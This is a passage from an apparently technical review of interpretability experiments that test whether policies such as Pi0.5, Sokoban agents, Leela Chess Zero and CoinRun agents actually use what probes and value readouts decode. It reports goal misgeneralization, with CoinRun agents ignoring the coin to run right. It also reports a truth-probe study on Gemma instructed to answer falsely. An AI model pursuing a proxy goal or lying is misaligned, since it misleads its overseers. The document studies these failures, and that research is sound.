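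The second test changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the scene the same. The layer-0 probe's output hardly changed, so it was probably measuring progress from the images alone. The researchers then trained a new probe at layer 10, adding examples with swapped instructions, all labelled 1 for no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33, partly because progress is harder to read at layer 10 and partly because the labels were crude. Because every swapped instruction had the same label, the new probe could have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the arm's movements without estimating progress towards the named object.

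The policy itself was no better at following the new instruction. In all ten test episodes on the fruit task, it kept reaching for the original fruit. The layer-10 features therefore contained information about the instruction that the probe could read but that did not stop the policy from pursuing the wrong goal. The probe that did not respond to the instruction matched the policy's behaviour more closely.

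To test steering, Bhardwaj and colleagues injected a vector at layer 0 that represented an apparent extra 20% of progress. Separate probes at later layers showed no change in progress. Each layer of this network adds its output to the existing activations, so the injected vector did not simply disappear. Either the later layers recomputed progress from the image, or the later probes read it from other directions. The policy's actions also did not move towards those at the correspondingly later point in the demonstration.

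This is weak evidence that Pi0.5 does not use progress. The action test used only five demonstrations, with five injections each, and tried one direction, one layer and one strength. The paper describes the strength in two ways, as a step of 0.2 and as a target value. The direction came from the layer-0 probe, which had failed the instruction test, so no single probe passed the instruction test and then failed the action test.

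The success criterion was also demanding. Suppose a robot has not yet grasped a bottle, and an injection makes its features indicate that the task is nearly complete. A policy that used progress might speed up or start to open its gripper, but it would have no reason to copy the movements of an arm that is already holding the bottle above the shelf. A better measure would be whether the injection moved the action further in a direction specified beforehand than a random injection did.

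The same type of readout still worked as a failure detector. On unfamiliar tasks, it distinguished disturbed episodes from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.917 for the best detector trained on examples of disturbances. On unfamiliar kinds of disturbance, such as blur or a blocked camera, it scored 0.960, compared with 0.894 for the trained detector.

### Ablating sparse-autoencoder features

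A single direction may mix several properties. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that tries to separate them by rewriting the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each d_i is a fixed direction, and f_i is how strongly it is active, which is zero for most entries on any one input. Researchers call the entries SAE features. To ablate a set S of them, one subtracts their contributions:

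$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i.$$

If the output changes, it depends on those contributions, though a researcher's label for an SAE feature may not describe what the feature does. If the output stays the same, the same information may be in other entries or in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Tiwari and colleagues used this method on a truth probe, so their results concern probes in general and not value readouts. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. They then ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 200 in each ranking shared 22 features. The overlap was around 12% at other cut-offs too, far above chance but still small.

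Ablating 16 of the SAE features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating sets that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. The random control is weak because most SAE features are inactive on a given input, so removing them changes almost nothing. The probe's own top 16 features are a more informative comparison. Removing them took away more than twice as much of the activations as removing the shared features, but flipped fewer answers. When the researchers chose the sets on half of the data and tested them on the other half, shared sets flipped 12.2% of the answers and probe-only sets flipped 8.5%, a smaller difference than before.

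Further ablations show what went wrong with the ranking:

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 SAE features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 shared SAE features | 12.1% |
| 16 most aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1% |
| 16 to which the model's choice is most sensitive | 5.4% |

The probe direction clearly affected the answers. Identifying the SAE features responsible requires considering how active they are as well as the probe's weights. Similarly, an SAE feature that aligns closely with a value readout but is seldom active would also be a poor explanation of a policy's choices.

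Ablation made the model less likely to say "True", whether or not the statement was true. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The flips therefore do not show that the researchers had found where the model decides to lie.

### Measuring whether an edit did its job

All four interventions rely on the edit changing the intended property and leaving the others alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure how well edits meet both conditions, using validation probes. They train these probes on separate data from the probes that guide the edit, and balance that data so that the properties are independent.

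Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target property. If P̂ is the validation probe's distribution after the edit and P* is the intended one, then

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

Here δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For erasure, P* gives each of the k possible answers the same probability, and δ is multiplied by k/(k−1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

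Selectivity is how little the edit changed another property. It has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. If Q and Q̂ are the validation probe's distributions for that property before and after the edit, then

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m}, \qquad m = \max(1 - \min Q,\; \max Q),$$

where m is the largest change possible. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing gets a low score despite its perfect selectivity.

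Suppose we edit a policy's features so that left should look better than right. After the edit, one validation probe gives "left is better" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. Another gives "the obstacle is on the left" a probability of 0.8 before the edit and 0.6 after it. The distance between these probabilities is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. With completeness at 0.9, reliability is about 0.82.

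Canby and colleagues tested edits to BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In the last layer, the best settings gave:

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit that switches the property | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Best nonlinear edit that switches the property | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeated linear erasure, as in amnesic probing | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

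The first and third rows used the same probes, so the gap comes from how the researchers used them. Nonlinear edits were more reliable in most earlier layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a larger model, Llama 3 8B. For value, the measures favour edits that reverse which action looks better over edits that remove value altogether.

High scores on validation probes do not show that the policy uses the property, because its later layers may use different information from what the probes detect. An edit could perfectly reverse value as measured by every probe while changing the features only along directions that the policy ignores.

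### Errors in both directions

Incomplete erasure can hide a real dependence. LEACE guarantees only that linear readouts fail, but a network's later layers are nonlinear and may still recover value. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts with a stricter condition that must hold within each subgroup. Suppose a feature rises with value in one task and falls with it in another. Its overall covariance with value can be zero, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but a policy that can distinguish the tasks can still read value from it.

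Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy. A network may also have backup pathways, components that are normally inactive on a task but take over when another component fails. The action then stays the same even though the edited component had been driving it. One remedy is to erase the property at every layer in turn. *LEACE* does this for part of speech in the language model LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rises from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure has no effect.

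Collateral damage causes the opposite mistake. A cruder eraser raised the same model's error to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated the model's reliance on part of speech. LEACE can also cause collateral damage, because it must alter every feature correlated with value. In the delivery robot's recordings, it would change the feature for the clear path even if the readout gave that feature no weight.

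An edit can also produce activations that no input would. Canby and colleagues point out that no English noun is neither singular nor plural, so erasing grammatical number matches no possible sentence, while switching it matches replacing "boy" with "boys". Their validation probes had not been trained on erased activations, which may partly explain why erasure scored so badly. Similarly, if an edit makes a robot's features indicate average prospects while its camera shows a smashed bottle, its next movement may show only how the network responds to a combination absent from its training.

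### The subspace illusion and its critics

Patching one direction can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, as in the earlier example with a disconnected, a dormant and a working unit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, reports the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete a sentence about two people, one of whom is named twice, with the other person's name. It uses the order of the names to do this. The researchers looked for directions that would make the model output the wrong name when they patched in activations from a sentence with the opposite order.

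| What they patched | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of one MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 47% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part later weights ignore | 14% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 141% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, minus the part later weights ignore | 128% | 63.1% |

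An MLP layer is a processing step between the model's attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that later weights ignore was removed, so Makelov and colleagues call the effect an illusion. The residual-stream direction passed the same check.

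*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label "illusion". It argues that features ordinarily vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction may include a part that those layers ignore. Its example is the working unit of the three-unit network, which copies its input to the output. Patching that unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. Patching only the part of its direction that later weights use, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8. The unit's direction would therefore fail the check, even though it is the one direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

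This calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the gap larger. But the illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled check, because the toy network has only one output and the part of any direction that affects it lies along the same line. The example therefore can't show whether the check works in larger networks.

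Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% of flipped answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, because their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, around 85% in one case. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if changing it reliably removes half of the preference, even if that change alone seldom flips an answer.

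The whole-layer result is the most useful part of this dispute for the control claim. If patching one direction in a layer changes the output but patching the whole layer does not, the direction probably does not show how that layer normally influences the output. The exception would be a layer in which two real signals usually cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues think is probably uncommon. Anyone who steers or patches a policy along a value direction can run the same comparison.

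### Results and their rival explanations

| Result | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing value changes the action | The policy uses value | The edit also removed correlated information, or was large enough to damage any network |
| Erasing value changes nothing | The policy does not use value | Value survives in nonlinear form, later layers rebuild it, or a backup pathway takes over |
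| Patching one direction changes the action | The direction normally carries value to the action | The patch activated a dormant pathway, or the two inputs differed in more than value |
| Steering changes the action as predicted | The policy acts on the value that the readout predicts | The readout direction overlaps with another feature that drives the action |
| Steering changes nothing | The policy ignores value | The layer, strength or direction was wrong, or the edit raised the value of every action equally |
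| Ablating SAE features changes the action | Those SAE features represent value | They affect the action in another way, such as a general bias towards one answer |
| A validation probe confirms that the edit reversed value | The later layers received the reversed value | The later layers read other directions than the probe does |

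## Game-playing policies where decoded content was tested for use

Games are well suited to testing whether a policy uses what a probe decodes. Researchers can build positions in which they know what an edit to the features should do, and many game networks store their features on a grid that matches the board. There is good evidence that content decoded from the features influences the policy's choices in networks trained on Sokoban, mazes or chess. In each case the content is a plan, a future move or a location, not an estimate of value.

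### Planned moves in Sokoban

The strongest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network called a DRC, which has three layers and runs them three times before each move. The network learned by reinforcement learning, and no part of its design simulates the game.

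At each layer, the network holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later step onto that square and, if so, from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. The probes did far better than probes trained on the raw observation, and adding the neighbouring squares barely improved them. The network therefore held information about the agent's future moves at the squares where those moves would happen.

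To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route to the same goal. Without edits, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

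| Layer edited | Agent's own route: probe vectors | Agent's own route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between untrained probes. One likely reason is that the experimenters chose the squares as well as the vectors, so any large disturbance on the short route may sometimes divert the agent. The gap in success rate between the probe's vectors and the random ones is therefore a better measure of what the probe's directions contribute. At layer 3, this gap is 71 percentage points for the agent's route and 76.5 for the box's.

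These edits closely fit the definition of use because they change behaviour over a whole episode in the direction the decoded content predicts. The agent also seems to improve its plan through repeated computation. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before acting, the decoded plan became more accurate. Recurrence also helped related agents in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), where the best recurrent Sokoban network, with four layers, earned more reward than the best non-recurrent one, with eight.

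### Better than the probes

A successful edit along a probe's direction may still work through a correlated feature. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined this possibility in a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected its 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and found that 59 represent future paths. A high value in a "right" channel at a square means a box or the agent will move right from there.

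The team first erased what each channel carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels edited doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

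They then tried to make the agent take a different action in 10,000 recorded situations, either by editing channels directly or by using probe vectors:

| What they edited | Actions changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for future box movements | 86.3% |
| Probe vectors for box movements | 82.5% |
| Channels for future agent movements | 53.2% |
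| Probe vectors for agent movements | 20.7% |

The first row is the least informative about planning because those channels hold little more than the action the network is about to output. The comparison between channels and probes matters more. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to weight on channels that correlate with the plan but do not carry it. The readout in the two-feature network had the same fault, but here the fault weakened the edits.

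The 20.7% is far below the success rates above 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved with similar probes, but differences between the tests may explain the gap. The agent's planned steps matter only when it is not pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues included moves with and without a push, whereas Bush and colleagues used levels in which the agent had a long walk ahead, and they repeated the edits on the short route at every step.

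Repeating an edit may matter a good deal in recurrent networks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that the hidden states of trained recurrent policies settle into cycles in mazes and simple video games, and soon return to them after a disturbance. If a single edit to such a policy has no lasting effect, the edit may simply have faded.

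### The location of the cheese

The agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) moves through a maze to reach a piece of cheese. Eleven of its channels track where the cheese is, and editing them draws the agent towards a square the researchers choose. They scored this effect based on how probable the policy made the path to that square. On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

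Placing the real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. This suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese, so the eleven channels are only part of what guides the agent. The comparison also gives an upper limit by showing how much the policy changes its route when all its information about the cheese changes together. A similar limit would be hard to get for value, because an experimenter can move the cheese without moving the walls, but making a scene better or worse usually means changing what is in it.

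### Future moves in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without the search, so the network picks a move after processing the position once. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has to choose just the knight move, but that move makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later.

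Leela's network has separate features for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and patched the features of one square from the altered position into the original. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker version of Leela, so that simple cues were unlikely to explain the results. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55.

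Two further experiments traced how the information moves. One attention head often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Leela also has heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a particular piece. Stopping the heads for the third move's piece from reading its landing square lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

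A probe that compares pairs of squares predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The probe and the patches identify the same squares, so the future move itself probably matters. But each patch replaced everything stored on a square, and the experiments mostly made the correct move less likely. Unlike the Sokoban experiments, they did not install a different plan and show that Leela followed it.

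The results also come from a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker version did not. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and across several lines of play, though this look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

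### When another influence wins

Look-ahead can influence a choice without determining it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output head to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could still decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. Cutting the connection between the third and first moves still made the correct move less likely. In one position, its probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. By the definition of use, the policy was using its look-ahead on these puzzles, even though it chose another move.

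The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela usually preferred a quiet move. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was still the favourite just before the last feed-forward step. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play, so they steered layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more and lost 129 that Leela had solved without steering. Steering with random vectors did much worse.

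Sandmann and colleagues found the steering vector without a probe, by calculating which change in the features would most alter the final policy's tendency to choose moves with a given effect on threats. Such a vector should affect the output almost by construction, so it is unsurprising that it changed Leela's moves. The evidence for the safety explanation is how often the change led to the correct move.

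In 97.0% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after Leela's choice. But the researchers had to run the network again on each resulting position to get these values, and the policy has processed only the current position when it chooses a move. The result therefore does not show that the policy failed to use a value it had already computed.

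### Good probes with no demonstrated effect

One exploratory project tried to change the goals of an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO. Linear probes predicted which achievement it would complete next, which item it would gather or craft, and which square it would interact with. Adding the probe vectors to its features did not make it pursue different goals.

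This failure is weak evidence about whether goals drive the agent, because probes on the raw observation were just as accurate. An agent standing next to a tree with an empty inventory will probably gather wood, and a probe can predict this from the scene. Editing weights worked better. The experimenter trained a copy of the agent on a single task, such as making torches, and then transplanted 500 to 50,000 of the changed weights into the original, which then performed the new task about as well as the copy. Small weight changes can therefore redirect this policy, but nothing the probes found could be used to do so.

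In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero agent (a network combined with search) for nine patterns that human players learn. One is the bridge, where two pieces can be connected in two ways, so the opponent cannot block both. They also built positions that the agent could win only by using a pattern correctly.

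By the end of training, probes could detect these winning patterns and the agent could use them. Dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, were harder to decode, and the agent still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests. But across 21 stages of training, the agent's play began to improve before the probes did, so this match between what probes can decode and what the agent does is weaker evidence of use than it looks. The search also passed the tests before the policy network did, so the network probably learned the patterns by imitating the search.

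The order of events is uncertain because Lovering and colleagues dated each improvement from a 5% rise over its starting level, and the two tests may differ in sensitivity. Dead cells are also a poor test of knowledge. If a game is already won, a wasted move doesn't affect the outcome, so an agent could recognise a dead cell and fill it anyway. Lovering and colleagues say they did not test whether errors in the representation cause errors in play.

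### The same task with different outcomes

Allchin's hidden-machine experiments, described earlier for their probe controls, include a more direct test. The machine's rules determine which symbol the agent should emit in each state. In one task, the string of symbols must contain an even number of 1s, so an agent choosing the last symbol should pick 1 if the count so far is odd and 0 if it is even.

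Allchin edited the features along the direction a probe used to decode the state, then checked whether the agent switched to the symbol the rules predict. The control was a random edit of the same size.

| Policies tested | Switched as predicted after state edit | Switched as predicted after random edit |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trained with an extra loss for predicting the state | 32% to 68% | 0% to 21% |
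| Five trained on reward alone, all on one task | 4% to 47% | 4% to 7% |

In the second group, three of the five policies responded more to the state edit than to the random one, and two did not. All five had the same architecture, task and training method, and differed only in their random seeds. Whether a policy uses decodable content can therefore depend on the seed, and a result from one policy may not apply to others trained the same way. Another explanation for the two null results is that the probe found a direction the policy doesn't use, while the policy used another copy of the state.

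The first group shows that training a network to represent something can lead the policy to use it. This is weaker evidence about ordinary policies, because the setup resembles a co-trained success head more than a readout fitted to a frozen network.

Allchin also ran a version with the language model Qwen2.5-3B on a seven-state machine. In one training run, the reward collapsed to 6% of the best achievable. A probe could still identify the state with 78% balanced accuracy (chance was 14% to 20%), so good information about the state was evidently not enough for good play.

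### A direct route that changes almost nothing

In most of these studies, researchers looked for information inside a network without knowing how it reached the output. *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (Jiang, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by supplying the information. The policy plays Tank Trouble, a game in which two tanks fire ricocheting shells at each other in a maze. For each of nine possible movements, a simulator ran about one second ahead and scored how safely the tank would avoid the shells. Some versions of the policy received these scores as inputs, while others multiplied them by a learned weight and added them directly to the scores for each action.

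Giving the policy the safety scores as inputs raised its win rate by 9.5 percentage points against one opponent and 7.3 against another. Adding the scores directly to the action scores gave gains of only 0.7 and 2.2 points, which were too uncertain to establish a benefit. When Jiang switched off the direct route in versions that had both, between 4 and 6 of the chosen actions changed across 9,216 recorded states.

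In 58.1% of those states, all nine movements had the same safety score, so adding the scores could not affect the choice. That leaves about 3,860 states in which a change was possible, and the direct route altered at most 0.16% of them. The reason is easy to state in terms of margins. If z is an action's score without the direct route and δ is the amount the route adds, the favourite action k stays the favourite whenever

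$$z_k - z_b > \delta_b - \delta_k \quad \text{for every other action } b.$$

If the top-ranked option leads by 3 points and the added amounts differ by no more than 0.5, it will stay first. The direct route may also have been of little use because the policy already received the same information as an input.

The experiment separates three questions: whether information is available, whether it changes an action through a particular route, and whether having it improves play. The higher win rates show that having the scores as inputs helped, but not how much the policy relies on them at any one moment, because Jiang's edits removed only the direct route. The policy and critic also share the inputs, so part of the gain could have come from a better critic during training.

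### Plans and scalar values

The table compares these cases with the one from robotics in which Bhardwaj and colleagues steered along an estimate of task progress:

| Content | Does it distinguish between actions? | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned moves in Sokoban | Yes | Changed the route as predicted |
| Cheese location | Yes, given the maze | Redirected the agent, though less than real cheese did |
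| Third move in chess | Yes | Made the correct first move less likely |
| State of a hidden machine | Yes, given the task | Changed the action in most policies but not all |
| Direct safety scores in Tank Trouble | Yes | Changed almost no actions |
| Next goal in Craftax | Yes | No change, but the probes only matched the raw observation |
| Task progress in Pi0.5 | No | No predicted change |

All the successes involve content that distinguishes between actions, but so do several of the failures, so such content is not sufficient for success. It is harder to judge whether it is necessary, because the only scalar in the table comes from a different kind of network and a small test with an uncertain measure of success. The Sokoban, maze and chess experiments edited plans and locations, not value readouts, so they provide no direct comparison. Their networks also store information by square,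 which helps researchers make precise edits, while a value estimate has no obvious place on a board.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect the pattern. One comes from how policies learn. A typical policy turns action scores z into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose it samples action a, which has advantage A. A basic policy-gradient update then pushes the score of each action b in proportion to

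$$A\,(\mathbf{1}_{b=a} - \pi(b)).$$

Adding this up over all actions gives A(1 − 1) = 0. Learning raises some scores relative to others but never pushes them all up or down together. It therefore doesn't directly encourage the policy to pass information that is the same for every action, such as V, to the output. Such information may still matter indirectly, for example if a chess policy takes more risks in losing positions. But a researcher would need to know about that habit in advance to predict the effect of steering V.

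A second reason is that a probe can calculate value from a plan. In Sokoban, every step costs 0.1 points. If the features mark each square that the agent will step onto, a linear readout can estimate the cost of the remaining steps by adding up the marks:

$$\hat{V} = c - 0.1 \sum_{x}\sum_{d} p_{x,d}.$$

Here p is 1 if the agent will leave square x in direction d and 0 otherwise, and c stands for the other expected rewards. The estimate is approximate because an agent may cross a square twice. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's value head probably does something similar by counting active squares in the path channels, but they did not test this.

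The formula gives every direction the same weight, because a step to the left counts as much as a step to the right. Steering to raise the predicted value would therefore lower all the marks equally. Suppose the marks at a fork are 0.9 for left and 0.4 for right. Lowering both by 0.2 gives 0.7 and 0.2, and the agent still goes left. Steering along the readout would not change the route, even though the readout would be accurate and every feature it uses would help drive the agent's behaviour. The route depends on the difference between the marks, which the readout discards.

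Plans and values contrast less sharply if we consider Q instead of V. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a Q-function. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, and both spread back along the possible paths. The strongest direction at a square suppresses the others, which is close to comparing actions by how well they turn out.

But the activity does not match the values that the agent's reward defines. A longer route earns less reward, so its Q-value should be lower, yet the network does not represent it more weakly. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that path connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer route. A readout fitted to actual returns would learn to subtract the penalty for the extra steps, and so would describe a comparison that this network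 does not make.

The Sokoban agent would be a good direct test of the pattern. On levels with two routes, one could fit a readout of V, a readout of the difference in Q between the two first moves, and the usual plan probes, all from the same layer, then steer along each with vectors of equal length. If steering along the Q-difference readout redirected the agent only to the extent that the readout overlapped with the plan vectors, the plan would be the better explanation. If steering still redirected it after the overlap was removed, that would be evidence that the agent also compares values.

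## When a trained critic and its policy disagree

A critic should be more closely tied to a policy's choices than a readout added later. It learns from the policy's own behaviour to predict the reward the policy was trained on, and the two often share most of their layers. In PPO, the critic's estimates also help determine which actions the policy learns to repeat. If even a critic can favour different actions from its policy, a head added after training is no more certain to show what drives the policy.

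### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues found a clear case of this disagreement in CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent with PPO. Its policy and critic had separate final layers on a shared convolutional network, so both used the same features.

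When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

The researchers compared the values the critic assigned to 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The critic, like the policy, had therefore learned a substitute for the coin, and on this evidence it could have been the same one.

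In a further test, the agent could walk through the end wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and was lower on the other side. An agent that followed these values would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far.

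V is enough to rank actions here, though it isn't in general, because moves near the wall earn no reward when the coin is elsewhere. The critic's estimate of Q for each move is therefore the discount, 0.999, times the value of the next state. If the critic's value were 9 for the space beside the wall and 6 for the space beyond it, staying would be worth 8.99 and moving on 5.99. The policy's choice to move on is therefore a real disagreement between the readout and the policy.

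Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and critic have different inductive biases, meaning that training steers them towards different solutions when several fit the data equally well. The two also had to learn different things. The policy could do well by heading right throughout a training level, without detecting the end. The critic had to predict how likely the agent was to reach the coin and how soon, and the wall was an excellent cue for that. Because the coin ended the episode, training never included a decision beyond the wall, so the policy and critic did not have to agree there.

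A linear readout fitted to the shared features on the training levels would learn from the same outcomes as the critic, so it would probably also give the wall a high value. A readout fitted on levels with moved coins might learn to detect the coin, if the features still contained it, and would then disagree with both the policy and the critic. Neither readout would show that the policy simply heads right.

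### Attribution maps and later CoinRun agents

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the critic's output. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the researchers caution that the coin might still have had some effect.

Such maps had given a different impression of an earlier CoinRun agent. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article from 2020, traced that agent's value estimate back to the objects its network detected, and found that coins raised the estimate and buzzsaws lowered it. The estimated chance of success once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Yet when the team behind the wall experiment ran this agent on levels with moved coins, it ignored the coins and ran to the end, so its policy did not seek out the coins that its critic had responded to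 in training.

On the levels with moved coins, the same tools no longer showed coins generally raising the value. Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote *Understanding RL Vision*, agreed that the agent was heading for the end of the level and not the coin, but he raised several problems with this analysis:

- The agent had learned on the original version of CoinRun, while the test levels came from a slightly different one, so the images were less familiar than the researchers had realised.
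- The researchers used the test levels both to select the most important directions in the features and to measure their effect on value. A coin direction might still have had some effect but been too weak to make the selection.
- A weaker effect could mean that the early layers detected the coin less well, or that the later layers gave it less weight. Hilton thought both were probably true.
- The pictures used to label a direction show only the images that activate it most. Coins could appear in most of those pictures even if the direction depended on them only slightly.

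These points weaken the claim that the critic stopped responding to coins, but they do not affect the wall test, which used only the critic's output and the agent's movements.

*Understanding RL Vision* also links the critic's features to the policy's behaviour. The researchers found a feature by tracing the value estimate, then used it to edit the network's weights by hand and make the network blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The policy therefore used a feature that also influenced the critic. This is compatible with the wall result, because two heads can combine the same features differently.

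Later work has reproduced the policy's behavior in the CoinRun experiment. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent again moved right past the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let PPO agents in the same setting ask a supervisor for help. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. The evidence that the critic disagreed with the policy still comes mainly from the original experiment.

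### AlphaZero's conflicting predictions

AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, has a different kind of conflict. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a predicted result, v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A tree search uses both outputs to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. Training then minimises

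$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

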